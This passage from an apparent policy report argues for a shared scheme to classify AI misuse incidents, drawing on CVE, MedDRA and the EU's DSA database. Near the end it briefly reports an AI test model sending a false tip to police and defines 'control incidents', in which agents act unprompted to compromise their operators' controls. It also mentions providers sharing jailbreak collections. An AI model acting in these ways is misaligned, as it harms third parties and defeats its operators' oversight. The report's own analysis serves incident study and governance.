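| Change with the ratio | Down 1% | Up 26% |

Without the ratios, pneumonia deaths would seem to have fallen by almost a third in a year, and Alzheimer's deaths to have nearly doubled.

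#### A misuse example

Suppose a misuse scheme narrows its definition of fraud. Coders code the same set of incidents, called a bridge, under both versions and find 120 frauds under the old definition and 90 under the new one. The ratio of new to old is 90 ÷ 120, or 0.75.

The database recorded 1,000 frauds in the last year of the old version and 900 in the first year of the new one, an apparent fall of 10%. But 900 frauds under the new version are equivalent to about 1,200 under the old one (900 ÷ 0.75), so fraud rose by about 20%. Converting the earlier year instead gives 750 (1,000 × 0.75), and the rise from 750 to 900 is also 20%.

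The precision of the result depends on the size of the bridge sample and on how many incidents moved in each direction. The death statisticians had well over a million records for their bridge, but a misuse database might have a few hundred. If the 90 frauds were all among the original 120, the ratio's margin of error is about 0.08, and the 900 frauds represent between about 1,090 and 1,340 under the old scheme. If 50 incidents left the category and 20 others entered it, the ratio is still 0.75, but the range widens to between about 1,040 and 1,430. Whoever publishes a ratio should therefore also publish how many incidents moved each way.

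A ratio can also go out of date when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the new definition of fraud keeps every romance scam but moves half the sextortion cases to sexual-image abuse. If the bridge contains equal numbers of each, the ratio for fraud is 0.75. If sextortion later grows to 80% of cases, the correct ratio is 0.6, and 900 frauds under the new definition represent 1,500 under the old one, not the 1,200 given by the old ratio. Causes of death usually change slowly enough for a bridge from 1996 to be useful in 1999, but misuse can change within months. The bridge should therefore include incidents from just before and just after the switch, and large types of fraud should have their own ratios.

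An organization that changes its AI model and its definitions at the same time needs a third round of coding to separate the two effects. Suppose the old model finds 120 frauds under the old definition, and the new model finds 108 under the old definition and 90 under the new one. Changing the model multiplies the count by 0.90 and changing the definition multiplies it by about 0.83, for a combined ratio of 0.75. An analyst with only the first and last figures would attribute the whole drop to the new definition.

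None of this corrects for better detection. If a provider's new detector finds twice as many scammers, the count doubles under both definitions, so the ratio between the two counts stays the same.

### A release procedure

A misuse scheme could combine MedDRA's timetable, ATT&CK's change logs and the bridge from death statistics. The numbers below are proposals.

The maintainers could revise fine terms twice a year and the broader published categories only once, in January, so that those categories never change partway through a year's count. Even two releases a year burden ATT&CK's users. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Sync Up With ATT&CK Sync!* explains that projects built on the catalog fall behind with each release, and the center built a tool that shows users what changed between any two versions.

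#### Stable codes and a change log

Each code should be a plain number that nobody ever reuses. If the maintainers change what a category covers, they should retire its code and issue a new one, which would have avoided the confusion over TA0005. Correcting a typo or adding an example doesn't require a new code.

The change log should give the reason for every change and show how to convert old counts. MITRE publishes ATT&CK's log in human-readable and machine-readable forms, and a misuse scheme should do the same.

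| Change | What happens to the code | How to convert old counts |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording, same meaning | Nothing | No conversion |
| Two categories merge | Both codes point to a new one | Combine them, counting each incident once |
| One category splits | The old code points to all its successors | Recode, or use a ratio for each successor |
| A definition widens or narrows | A new code replaces the old one | Use a ratio |
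| New conduct gets a code | A provisional code opens | Recode where the facts exist, otherwise enter "unknown" |

#### Triggers for review

The maintainers should review a facet before the next scheduled release if any of these happens:

- More than 5% of new incidents fall under "other".
- Coders from at least two organizations describe the same missing feature in five or more incidents.
- The year's most serious incidents have the same codes as ordinary ones.
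- Coder agreement falls below the minimum that the facet had to meet before release.

A review does not have to lead to a change in the scheme. If coders agree less often because a new group has had little training, rewriting the definitions would only add another break in the figures.

#### The bridge

Before each yearly release, coders could code a random sample of 300 recent incidents under both the old and new versions of the scheme. They could then do the same for incidents from the first months after the switch. At 15 minutes an incident, coding the first 300 a second time would take one coder 75 hours. The coders should not see the earlier codes.

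A sample of 300 would give a usable ratio for fraud but not for a category with ten incidents. For small categories, the maintainers should recode every case or show a break in the series, so that nobody draws a trend line across it. Providers would also need their own bridges, because a public database contains the cases that journalists noticed, and its ratio may be wrong for a company's banned accounts.

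#### Provisional codes

Some conduct changes too quickly for a yearly release to keep up. The ICD reserves a block of codes for new diseases, and the World Health Organization used one of them, U07.1, for COVID-19 in early 2020. Countries could then begin counting deaths without waiting for a new revision.

The maintainers of a misuse scheme could open a provisional code within weeks, with a short definition, two or three example cases and an expiry date a year later. By that date, they would have to make the code permanent, merge it into another or withdraw it. Its number would stay in the log whichever they chose.

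"AI agent ran the operation" would be a good first category to add. It belongs in the facet for the AI's contribution, so coders would still record the method as "romance scam" or "computer intrusion", and the method totals wouldn't need a bridge between versions. Anthropic's proposal for categories that cut across ATT&CK would work in much the same way.

Analysts should read the first figures for a provisional code carefully, because organizations will start using it at different times. If three providers used the code in March and nine did in September, much of the increase in recorded incidents could come from the six that joined. The published table should give the number of organizations beside the number of incidents, and analysts looking for a trend should compare only figures from organizations that used the code throughout.

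## Who owns the scheme and who may assign codes

A provisional code is useful only if organizations accept the issuer's authority. The owner of a misuse scheme would also have to decide who may code cases, who settles disagreements and who pays. These choices can affect incident counts as much as the definitions do. If each provider made the final decision on its own cases, a low fraud count might only mean that its staff were lenient in coding them.

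Ownership consists of at least five powers, and one organization doesn't have to hold them all.

| Power | CVE | MedDRA |
|---|---|---|
| Setting definitions | A board approves the rules | A committee of regulators and industry associations oversees a maintenance organization, which decides on terms |
| Assigning codes | More than 530 numbering authorities, many of them software makers | Drug companies, regulators and researchers code the reports they handle |
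| Ruling on appeals | A hierarchy of supervisors above the numbering authorities | No central body rules on individual reports, but regulators can challenge a company's coding |
| Paying for the work | The US government pays for central services, and numbering authorities cover their own costs | Companies pay subscriptions |
| Holding the data | MITRE runs a public list | Regulators and companies hold the reports |

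### How CVE restrains software makers

The CVE Board has 21 full members and three liaisons, as board member Tod Beardsley explained for runZero (2026). Many work for US software vendors, and none represents a foreign government. MITRE runs the program from day to day, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, pays for it. CISA has only three of the 24 seats, but Beardsley thinks paying for everything gives it outsized influence.

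On its website, the CVE Program describes a hierarchy under the board. Organizations called roots recruit and supervise groups of numbering authorities. Two top-level roots, CISA and MITRE, report to the board.

A software maker that numbers flaws in its own products has an obvious motive to overlook some of them. The CVE Program's current rules limit its freedom in several ways:

- The maker's first chance to assign a number lasts only 72 hours if the flaw is already public. If it refuses or doesn't answer, a root decides whether the flaw is real. If so, the root must have another authority number it within a further 72 hours.
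- If a maker admits that a flaw exists, other authorities should agree. The rules don't give its denials the same weight.
- A maker that attaches restrictive legal terms to requests for a number loses its right to go first.
- The board can revoke an authority's status for serious or repeated violations.

These protections are weaker for unpublished flaws. If the maker denies that the flaw exists, the person who found it has to open a dispute. Under the CVE Program's 2022 dispute policy, the dispute went first to the authority responsible for the product, which was often the maker itself.

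Supervisors can have conflicts of interest too. The software company Red Hat is both a numbering authority and a root, and anyone who disagrees with its decisions as a root can appeal to MITRE. But MITRE is also the program's secretariat and a backup numbering authority, so it may have to review one of its own decisions before the dispute reaches a wider council.

The 72-hour rule would work for some AI misuse. Suppose a bank publishes an account of a scam run with ChatGPT. The bank could ask OpenAI to code the case and go to a backup coder if OpenAI declined. But if OpenAI alone knew about the scam, nobody else could make the request.

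### The contract that nearly lapsed

On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that its government contract to run CVE would expire the next day. MITRE planned to keep the website up but add no new records after April 16, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported that CISA extended the contract late on April 15. The extension lasted 11 months.

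Matt Hartman, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity at the time, blamed contract administration and denied that there had been a funding problem. CVE had one funder and no reserve, so either problem could have stopped it and left security teams waiting for new records.

The scare also showed that the CVE Board, which approved the program's rules, didn't know what MITRE was being paid to do as its operator. The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* reports that board members asked for the terms of CISA's $57.8 million contract with MITRE. By September 2025 they had received no answer. One member filed a freedom-of-information request, but the government denied it for lack of detail, according to the board's minutes.

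Several alternatives soon appeared:

- Some board members announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, which they had formed in August 2024. They wanted it to run the program, with CISA as one of several contributors.
- CIRCL, a computer emergency center in Luxembourg, launched GCVE, a system in which organizations can assign their own identifiers without going through a central authority.
- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened a European Vulnerability Database in May 2025. An EU law had already required it. The database uses CVE numbers, so it would not have replaced them.

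Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek (2025), in *CVE at a Crossroads*, proposed separating the identifiers from the services that use them. An international catalog with several funders would issue identifiers and keep the basic records. Each country or region could run its own services, such as advice on which security flaws to fix first. They feared that without reform, competing numbering systems would bring back the confusion of the 1990s.

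CISA argued that it should stay in charge because private organizations face conflicts of interest. Software companies, for example, may prefer not to publicize flaws in their own products. Board members told The Record that the US government was just one of 470 contributors and didn't set the program's strategy. Over six months, US taxpayers had paid for about 2,264 of nearly 23,500 new records, or 9.6%.

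That figure supports the board members' view of who does most of the coding, but it leaves out the cost of the website, the shared database and the staff who keep the system running, so it doesn't show that CVE could do without the government. If the central list had stopped working in April 2025, hundreds of volunteers could have kept finding flaws but would have had no central place to record them.

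A misuse scheme could avoid this by keeping a year's budget in reserve and capping any one funder's share at, say, 20%, which would give it time to replace a funder that left. If two or three other organizations held copies of the list, it would remain available even if the operator closed.

### Who controls CVE in late 2026

CVE's funding is now more secure. CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract to remove the looming expiry date. Sources told CSO that the program appeared to have become a protected line in CISA's budget. The board heard in January that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to minutes that CSO quotes. But the program still depends on CISA, its only federal sponsor.

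Two members of Congress tried to write CVE into law through an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment would have put the program formally under CISA and replaced the current board with one of at most 15 members. CISA's director would have appointed the rotating members but could have removed them only for cause. The program's funding would have stayed available until spent.

On June 30, 2026, the House rejected a plan for debating the bill that included the amendment. The House Rules Committee later left the amendment out, so it got no vote in July, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

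Beardsley liked parts of the proposal. He wanted the board to be able to order improvements from MITRE and see them happen, but he worried that explicit US control might lead other countries to build their own numbering systems. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee CVE at CISA, welcomed legal recognition but warned against rules too rigid to adapt to AI. DiMolfetta reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (2026) that she was about to leave the agency.

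Europe is gaining influence without creating a separate list. ENISA became a root in November 2025 and wants to become a top-level root, alongside CISA and MITRE. About a fifth of the numbering authorities are European. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho, who heads ENISA's work on vulnerabilities, described a federation in which organizations in Europe, Japan and perhaps other regions would supervise the authorities in their own regions.

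A pilot announced in 2026 would also let selected AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws they find with their own models. Many of these flaws will presumably be in other companies' software. A company classifying misuse of its own model would have a more direct conflict of interest.

In September 2026, CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records. It suggests measuring how quickly the program makes decisions and how well it identifies and resolves conflicts of interest. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the plan sets no targets or deadlines for these measures. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck says that CISA could already calculate many of the suggested measures but doesn't publish them.

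### The backlog in the National Vulnerability Database

The CVE program also failed to set clear expectations for how complete a record should be, so many records arrived without a severity score, a weakness type or a usable product name. Analysts at the NVD, which NIST runs, filled in the gaps. Thousands of organizations came to depend on this work, which is called enrichment.

In early 2024, the contract that supplied staff for enrichment lapsed, and unfinished records piled up. NIST eventually found more money, but Leiserson and colleagues reported that it had still not cleared the backlog in 2025. That April, NIST decided to put off work on flaws from before 2018.

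Workload was a problem as well as money. The number of CVE records submitted to the NVD rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, so a team that could just keep up in 2020 could have handled only about 28% of the records in 2025. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were a third higher than a year earlier, and AI tools are now finding flaws even faster. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports more than 67,000 new CVE records by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 for the year.

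CISA now also adds missing details to some records, but a second central team doesn't remove the cause. The organization that finds a flaw usually knows which product and version it affects. When it leaves those details out, an analyst elsewhere has to work them out again. Tom Alrich, who works on product identifiers, told Starks that a large and growing share of new records lacks a machine-readable identifier.

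For a misuse scheme, this is an argument for having providers, banks and public databases code their own cases, since they have the evidence and their capacity can grow with their caseload. A central team could do better by checking samples than by trying to complete every record. The scheme should also reject any record that lacks a mandatory field, unless the coder has entered "undetermined".

AI models could do some central enrichment cheaply, but they couldn't fill in facts that the provider had left out, such as how many accounts a scammer used.

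### How MedDRA pays its way

MedDRA belongs to the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), the successor to the conference that created it. ICH has been a nonprofit association under Swiss law since 2015. Its MedDRA Management Committee sets the terminology's direction and supervises its finances. The committee's members are regulators and drug-industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan, along with the British and Canadian regulators. Drug companies are represented through their associations, but no company has its own seat.

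The committee leaves decisions about terms to a contractor, the Maintenance and Support Services Organization. Subscribers submit evidence with their requests to add or move terms, and the contractor's medical staff accept, reject or postpone them. The staff ask users for comments before changing the upper levels of the hierarchy. A drug company can't create an official code itself, but it doesn't need to persuade a committee of governments to add one.

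Companies pay an annual subscription to use MedDRA, which rises with their revenue. Regulators and non-commercial users such as universities pay nothing. This funding is more secure than CVE's, because thousands of subscribers would have to leave before MedDRA lost all its income.

MedDRA's subscription model would be hard to copy at first for an AI misuse scheme. Drug companies subscribe largely because regulators require or expect reports in MedDRA terms, and no regulator yet requires AI companies to use a shared misuse vocabulary. MedDRA's license also restricts sharing the terminology with non-subscribers. A misuse scheme would be better off publishing its codes freely, since journalists and volunteers supply many of the public cases. It could charge large companies for membership, training and audits instead.

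MedDRA's owner doesn't hold the patients' reports. Drug companies keep their own files and send reports to regulators, who run databases such as EudraVigilance. In many countries, doctors and patients can also report directly to regulators. If a company chose a mild term for a serious side effect, a regulator might therefore discover it by comparing the company's reports with others or inspecting its files. The US regulator helped uncover the miscoding in the paroxetine trial described earlier.

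Under both precedents, companies may code problems with their own products, but outsiders can check their work by testing the software or inspecting the drug company's files. A misuse scheme would have no such check on providers unless they agreed to one or a law required it.

### Candidate owners for a misuse scheme

#### A standards body

ISO and its national members could give the definitions international standing, and no AI company or government could change them alone. A committee is already drafting a reporting format, ISO/IEC 25870. ISO can also appoint a maintenance agency to keep a list of codes current between editions of a standard, as the Swiss company SIX does for the three-letter currency codes.

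The main drawback is that a formal standard takes years, which is far too long for a provisional code. A maintenance agency could act faster, but ISO wouldn't normally rule on whether a particular scam belonged under fraud or extortion, so somebody else would have to hear appeals.

#### A government institute

NIST can convene competitors without asking any of them to accept another's definitions. Its May 2026 workshop covered misuse, and its listed speakers included people from Google, the AI Incident Database, MITRE, Japan's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. NIST also isn't a regulator, which may help because a company that expects a fine has a reason to report less. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine industries and found that few systems succeed at both learning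 from incidents and punishing those responsible.

H.R. 9333, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give NIST a formal role. In June 2026, Representative Deborah Ross offered a revised text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026). The revised text would direct NIST to bring together companies, researchers, civil society groups and federal agencies to agree on common definitions of terms, including "misuse" and "incident". Reporting would be voluntary.

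The bill would do less for a misuse scheme than this suggests. Its national database would cover AI "flaws", conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a safety or security policy. A flaw requires neither malicious intent nor harm, so a weakness that let scammers get around a model's safeguards might qualify, but "Date Bait" itself would not. For incidents, NIST would only have to convene people to consider a voluntary tracking process, develop definitions and assess whether tracking would be worth the cost. The proposed classification distinguishes security incidents from safety incidents but leaves open where misuse belongs.

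The bill would let NIST keep the database itself or choose a university, a research institution or a group of them to do so. It provides no funding for the work and no procedure for appeals. NIST would have three years to report to Congress. Even if the bill became law, it would settle only one of the five powers, setting definitions, and part of another, holding the data.

The main weakness of any government owner is that other governments may not trust it. This matters more for misuse than for software flaws, because some misuse cases involve accusations against a government's police or intelligence services. Few people would want the Chinese government to rule on OpenAI's case involving a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, and China might object just as strongly to an American agency. An agency can also lose staff or money for reasons unrelated to the scheme, as the contract crisis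 showed.

#### An industry body

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could probably start soonest. Its members have the conversations and the investigators, could afford to pay for the work, and could agree on codes for confidential cases before anybody published them.

But the companies would be setting the definitions, coding their own cases and ruling on complaints about the results. This could distort the figures even if no company lied. Members might agree that a refused request isn't an incident, or open a case only when they have proof of intent. They could defend either choice on practical grounds, but both would lower the total. CISA's objection to private control of CVE is stronger here, because outsiders can't inspect the incidents.

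An industry body that owned the scheme would need outside voting members and an independent appeals process from the start. It might be better suited to running the confidential exchange where providers learn that they have banned the same group.

#### An independent nonprofit

The AI Incident Database already numbers incidents, and its editors have years of experience with disputed cases. They also have less commercial reason than an AI provider to make misuse look rare. A new nonprofit modeled on the CVE Foundation could be similarly independent and include seats for governments and companies.

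But independence doesn't bring in evidence or money. Wei and Heim note that the existing public databases lack support from industry and government, and that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. In eight of the nine industries they studied, incident reporting didn't rely on independent databases alone. A nonprofit owner would need written commitments from providers to submit cases, or it would still mainly code incidents that journalists had noticed.

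Funding could also threaten its independence. If one AI company supplied half the budget, the staff might hesitate to record a disputed case against that company. The 20% cap would help, provided companies with the same owner counted as one funder.

#### A federation

In a federation, several organizations would share definitions and identifiers but code cases and hold evidence separately. A European agency could handle cases that EU law keeps confidential, a Japanese institute could do the same in Japan, and the AI Incident Database could cover public reports. If one member lost its funding, the others could keep working.

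US aviation shows that one database can draw on many sources. Wei and Heim describe a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife, which estimated that 91% of collisions reached the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports in the database and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported. This overlap is useful as long as somebody recognizes which reports describe the same incident, so a federation would need shared identifiers.

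Members of a federation can also come to apply the codes differently. European members might count lawful police surveillance as misuse while American members left it out, and each might adapt the codes to its own laws. CVE limits this risk by letting roots add local rules only if they don't conflict with the common ones. A misuse federation would need the same restriction and one body with the final say on definitions. Members would still have to agree on who controls that body, which is the ownership problem on a smaller scale.

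### Dividing the powers

A federation with a small nonprofit at its center looks like the best option, because none of the other candidates could exercise all five powers well. The nonprofit would keep the definitions and the public list, and the members would assign most of the codes. NIST or a standards body could help write the first version without having to run the scheme afterward. The table is a proposal.

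| Power | Holder | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Setting definitions | A board of providers, governments, researchers, banks and victims' groups | No group has a majority, and the board publishes its reasons |
| Assigning codes | The organization that has the evidence | Outside reviewers recode a random sample |
| Ruling on appeals | A panel whose members don't work for anyone involved | A fixed deadline and a published decision |
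| Paying for the work | Companies, in proportion to revenue, plus governments and foundations | A 20% cap per funder and a year's reserve |
| Holding the data | The nonprofit for public records; providers and regulators for confidential evidence | Several copies of the public list, and supervised access for reviewers |

The board should also be able to see the operator's contract and budget, which CVE's board could not.

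The sample of providers' codes is the hardest part to get right. Suppose 12 providers each record 1,000 cases a year. At 15 minutes a case, recoding all of them would take 3,000 hours, while checking 150 per provider would take 450. If 10% of a provider's codes were wrong, a sample of that size would estimate its error rate to within about five percentage points.

A provider can also lower its total by never opening a case, so reviewers would miss a lot if they looked only at recorded cases. They should also check another 150 investigations that each provider closed as "not misuse". That would double the work to 900 hours, still less than a third of the time needed to recode everything.

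The direction of the errors matters too. Suppose reviewers change 20 of a provider's codes and find that 17 of the originals were too mild and three too severe. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that favorable to the provider would happen less than once in 700 samples. The reviewers would have good reason to examine the provider's training and instructions, though they wouldn't have proved that anyone cheated.

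CVE can revoke the status of a numbering authority that keeps breaking the rules, because somebody else can examine the software and assign IDs to its flaws. A misuse scheme that expelled a provider would lose its best source of evidence about misuse of that provider's models. It would usually be better to keep the provider, publish its error rate beside its figures, and have outside reviewers approve its codes until the errors stopped favoring it. The provider would have to let those reviewers read some of its users' conversations, so confidentiality and liability would affect whether it joined.

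## Why organizations adopt a shared scheme, and what holds AI companies back

AI providers are not obliged to join a shared scheme for classifying misuse. Organizations were also reluctant to adopt CVE and MedDRA at first. Security companies took up CVE because it solved a problem they already had, and governments required it later. Regulators adopted MedDRA first, and drug companies followed.

### How CVE and MedDRA spread

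In May 1999, four months before CVE's launch, MITRE brought together 12 security vendors and research organizations to agree on the first list, according to *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*. The CVE website published vendors' declarations that they intended to make their products compatible. Compatibility required little of a scanner maker, which could keep its own name for each flaw and add a CVE number beside it. Customers could then compare its results with those of other products.

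The US government adopted CVE after the security industry did. In *Guidelines to Federal Organizations Use of the CVE Vulnerability Naming Scheme*, a draft for NIST, Mell and Grance (2001) advised US agencies on how to buy and use security products that supported CVE. In the final version, *Use of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Vulnerability Naming Scheme* (2002), they noted that the security industry had already widely accepted CVE, and told agencies to use it. According to the CVE Program, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs US military networks, ordered the use of security products with CVE identifiers in June 2004. NIST built the National Vulnerability Database on the CVE list in 2005. According to MITRE, CVE numbers also became part of SCAP, a set of standards that lets software check automatically whether an agency complies with security rules.

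CVE was in use for about three years before the US government recommended it and five years before any agency required it. That requirement applied to what the military bought and didn't make software makers disclose flaws in their products.

MedDRA spread in nearly the opposite order. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began coding reports with it in November 1997, before its general release, and dropped an older American terminology called COSTART. In 2003 the EU and Japan began requiring MedDRA in electronic reports of side effects. The FDA proposed a similar rule that year but ended up only recommending MedDRA. Drug companies use it for American reports anyway.

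A company selling one drug in all three regions had its own reason to switch, because it could stop translating between terminologies. But switching meant retraining staff and converting old reports, and a company selling in a single market would have had little reason to pay for that until its regulator asked it to switch.

An AI misuse scheme doesn't yet have either advantage. Providers would do much of the work of classifying incidents, while banks and researchers would get much of the benefit, and no regulator yet expects misuse reports in a shared vocabulary. Still, providers will use a vocabulary voluntarily if their readers already know it. Anthropic mapped its 832 banned accounts to ATT&CK because security teams use it every day.

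### What a reporting duty doesn't buy

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to file every moderation decision, such as removing a post or suspending an account, in a public database. Each filing, called a statement of reasons, must include a category from a fixed list. The largest platforms started filing in September 2023, and other platforms became subject to the requirement in February 2024.

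*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analyzed all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms filed under the law in the first 100 days. On five of the platforms, the most common category was "scope of platform service", which covers everything from nudity to posts in the wrong language. Platforms could add keywords to be more specific, but four of the eight never did. YouTube attached a keyword to about 83% of its statements, always "other", because it had not finished matching its own rules to the list. X labeled 99.8% of the content it moderated as "synthetic media", a label meant for things like AI-generated images.

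The written explanations were no better. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024) studied a sample that also included shops and app stores. More than 99% of the decisions cited the platform's terms of service instead of a law, and Facebook cited the same section of its terms every time.

The European Commission revised the categories on July 1, 2025. It also introduced common templates for the summary reports that platforms publish separately. The first reports in the new format came out in February 2026, according to the Commission. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight platforms' reports with the 630 million statements that the same platforms had filed for the second half of 2025. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, and its two columns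 should roughly match.

| Platform | Actions filed in the database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

YouTube reported about 175 times as many actions as it filed. For a different kind of action, those that followed notices of illegal content, Snapchat filed 1.76 million and reported 2,961. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell whether the platforms made mistakes or counted differently. Two years after the first study, X was still labeling almost everything "synthetic media".

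The categories may be part of the problem. The European Commission's *API and Schema* page shows that "scope of platform service" became "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", and that the Commission dropped "pornography or sexualized content" without naming a replacement. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) notes that the keywords "nudity" and "adult sexual material" now belong to the "other violation" category. A platform that removes pornography under its own rules therefore had a specific category for it in 2024 but now has only a catch-all.

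The catch-all also overlaps with the specific categories in the published list. A platform that removes a scam can correctly report it as either "scams and/or fraud" or "other violation", since its terms forbid scams, and the list has no rule for choosing between them. Ranucci and colleagues had a language model sort passages from the policies of 31 services into the categories, and it chose "other violation" most often, in 21% of its assignments. That result is weak evidence, because the model agreed poorly with the one person who checked a sample, especially on this category.

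A misuse scheme could allow "other" only when no specific code fits. It could also have software check each record before accepting it, as Trujillo and colleagues recommend for the platforms' reports. This would catch a missing code or a wrong format, but it would have accepted X's "synthetic media" every time, so somebody also has to read the records and ask questions. Drug regulators do this with MedDRA reports because they search them for new side effects. A law that required misuse codes but did not fund anyone to use them would probably produce data like that in the EU's database.

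### Why a record of harm is a legal risk

The founder of the AI Incident Database expected companies to contribute incident data, but eight years later most don't. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames liability law. Someone who sues a company for damages has to show that harm occurred, and can demand to see the company's incident records, which document harm and often its cause. The more thoroughly a company investigates an incident, the more evidence it creates that can be used against it.

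The legal risk has grown recently. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and the parties to about 2,000 other lawsuits were waiting on the outcome. McGregor finds that many companies instead collect user complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without requiring the companies to call anything a harm.

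This argument applies only partly to misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish accounts of scams and espionage, for which someone else is mainly to blame. Providers take a greater risk by disclosing when they first noticed an account, how long it stayed open, and which safeguard failed. If a provider's records showed that its software flagged a scammer three weeks before anyone banned him, a victim who paid during those weeks could argue that the provider should have prevented the loss. Providers would probably object less to a form with fields for the scammer's aim and method than to one with fields for detection dates.

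Keeping no records is risky too, because a company may not be able to show that it took a known problem seriously. McGregor tells corporate lawyers that incident data is the best way to support a claim that products are getting safer.

He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This could make products safer, but outsiders would be unable to count the incidents. He advises governments to start with AI security incidents. They have coordinated security data for decades through systems like CVE, and most people accept that this serves companies as well as the public. Collecting evidence of harm that could cost powerful companies money is politically much harder. He thinks governments could broaden their collection once they have the staff and experience.

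### Privacy, competition, reputation and secrecy

Besides lawsuits, companies worry about privacy, since conversations with a chatbot can contain names, bank details and private messages, including those of victims. The EU's database avoids this problem by leaving out the moderated content and forbidding personal data, but that leaves the category as the main information about what happened. Providers could share misuse codes on the same terms. Privacy is a bigger obstacle to checking the codes, since a reviewer has to read at least some of the conversations.

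Competition law is a concern because providers are rivals. If they exchange information about customers and then all refuse to serve the same ones, their actions can look like an illegal boycott. In 2014, US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. That statement helps providers share information about hackers, but it didn't address romance scams or fake nudes.

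A provider that reports openly can also look worse than one that says nothing. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the police criticized a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. This was an accident, not misuse, but the first provider to publish a full count of scams on its service could face similar criticism, while a rival that never looked for scams would avoid it. If all providers published on the same day and in the same format, at least none would have to go first.

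Providers also want to keep their detection methods secret. Detailed categories can reveal these methods, as discussed earlier, and so can dates. If a record showed that a scam network opened its accounts in January and the provider noticed in March, the scammers would learn that new accounts last about two months. Publishing quarterly totals, without dates for individual cases, would remove most of that risk.

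### The case against starting with security

If governments collected only security incidents, they would miss most of the misuse that the public databases record. In MIT's labeling, only six incidents fall under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, compared with 193 under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The true share of cyberattacks is surely higher, because victims of hacking often keep quiet and reporters rarely learn that AI was involved. Even so, a bank or a school would find little useful in a database of security incidents.

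The size of the gap depends on what "security" means. Under McGregor's guardrail rule, a scam run with ChatGPT could count, but a fake nude made with an app designed to undress people would not, because the app has no safeguard to defeat. Cases of sexual imagery and harassment would therefore be the most likely to be left out, and their victims have few other ways to get them counted.

Broadening the scheme later may also take a long time. CVE is 27 years old and still lists vulnerabilities, not the harm attackers do with them.

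The US government already seems to be following this order. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an AI agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer explains that the guidance doesn't treat an agent as the primary cause if someone hostile directed it. A White House task force is designing a separate process for AI developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents, but neither channel has an obvious place for "Date Bait".

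McGregor is probably right that governments can collect security data first, but a shared scheme could still define fraud, sexual imagery and harassment from the beginning. Banks, charities and public databases could then code those cases while governments gather the security ones. If the first version covered only security, each of these organizations would keep inventing its own categories for the rest.

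### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

Some providers already exchange information in private. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share it. The pilot includes Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and covers three categories:

- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws in advanced models, such as jailbreaks and ways to corrupt training data
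- threats, meaning attempts to get unauthorized access to models or manipulate them
- "capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or offensive hacking

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* said the details of how the agreement worked were unclear. The Frontier Model Forum disclosed a little more in a February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, which said members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The update gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much the members share or whether some of them mostly receive.

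The agreement shows that rivals can exchange sensitive material under rules that protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Members may use what they receive only for listed purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models and improving safeguards. But the three categories cover mostly attacks on models and catastrophic risks, so romance scams and fake nudes fit none of them.

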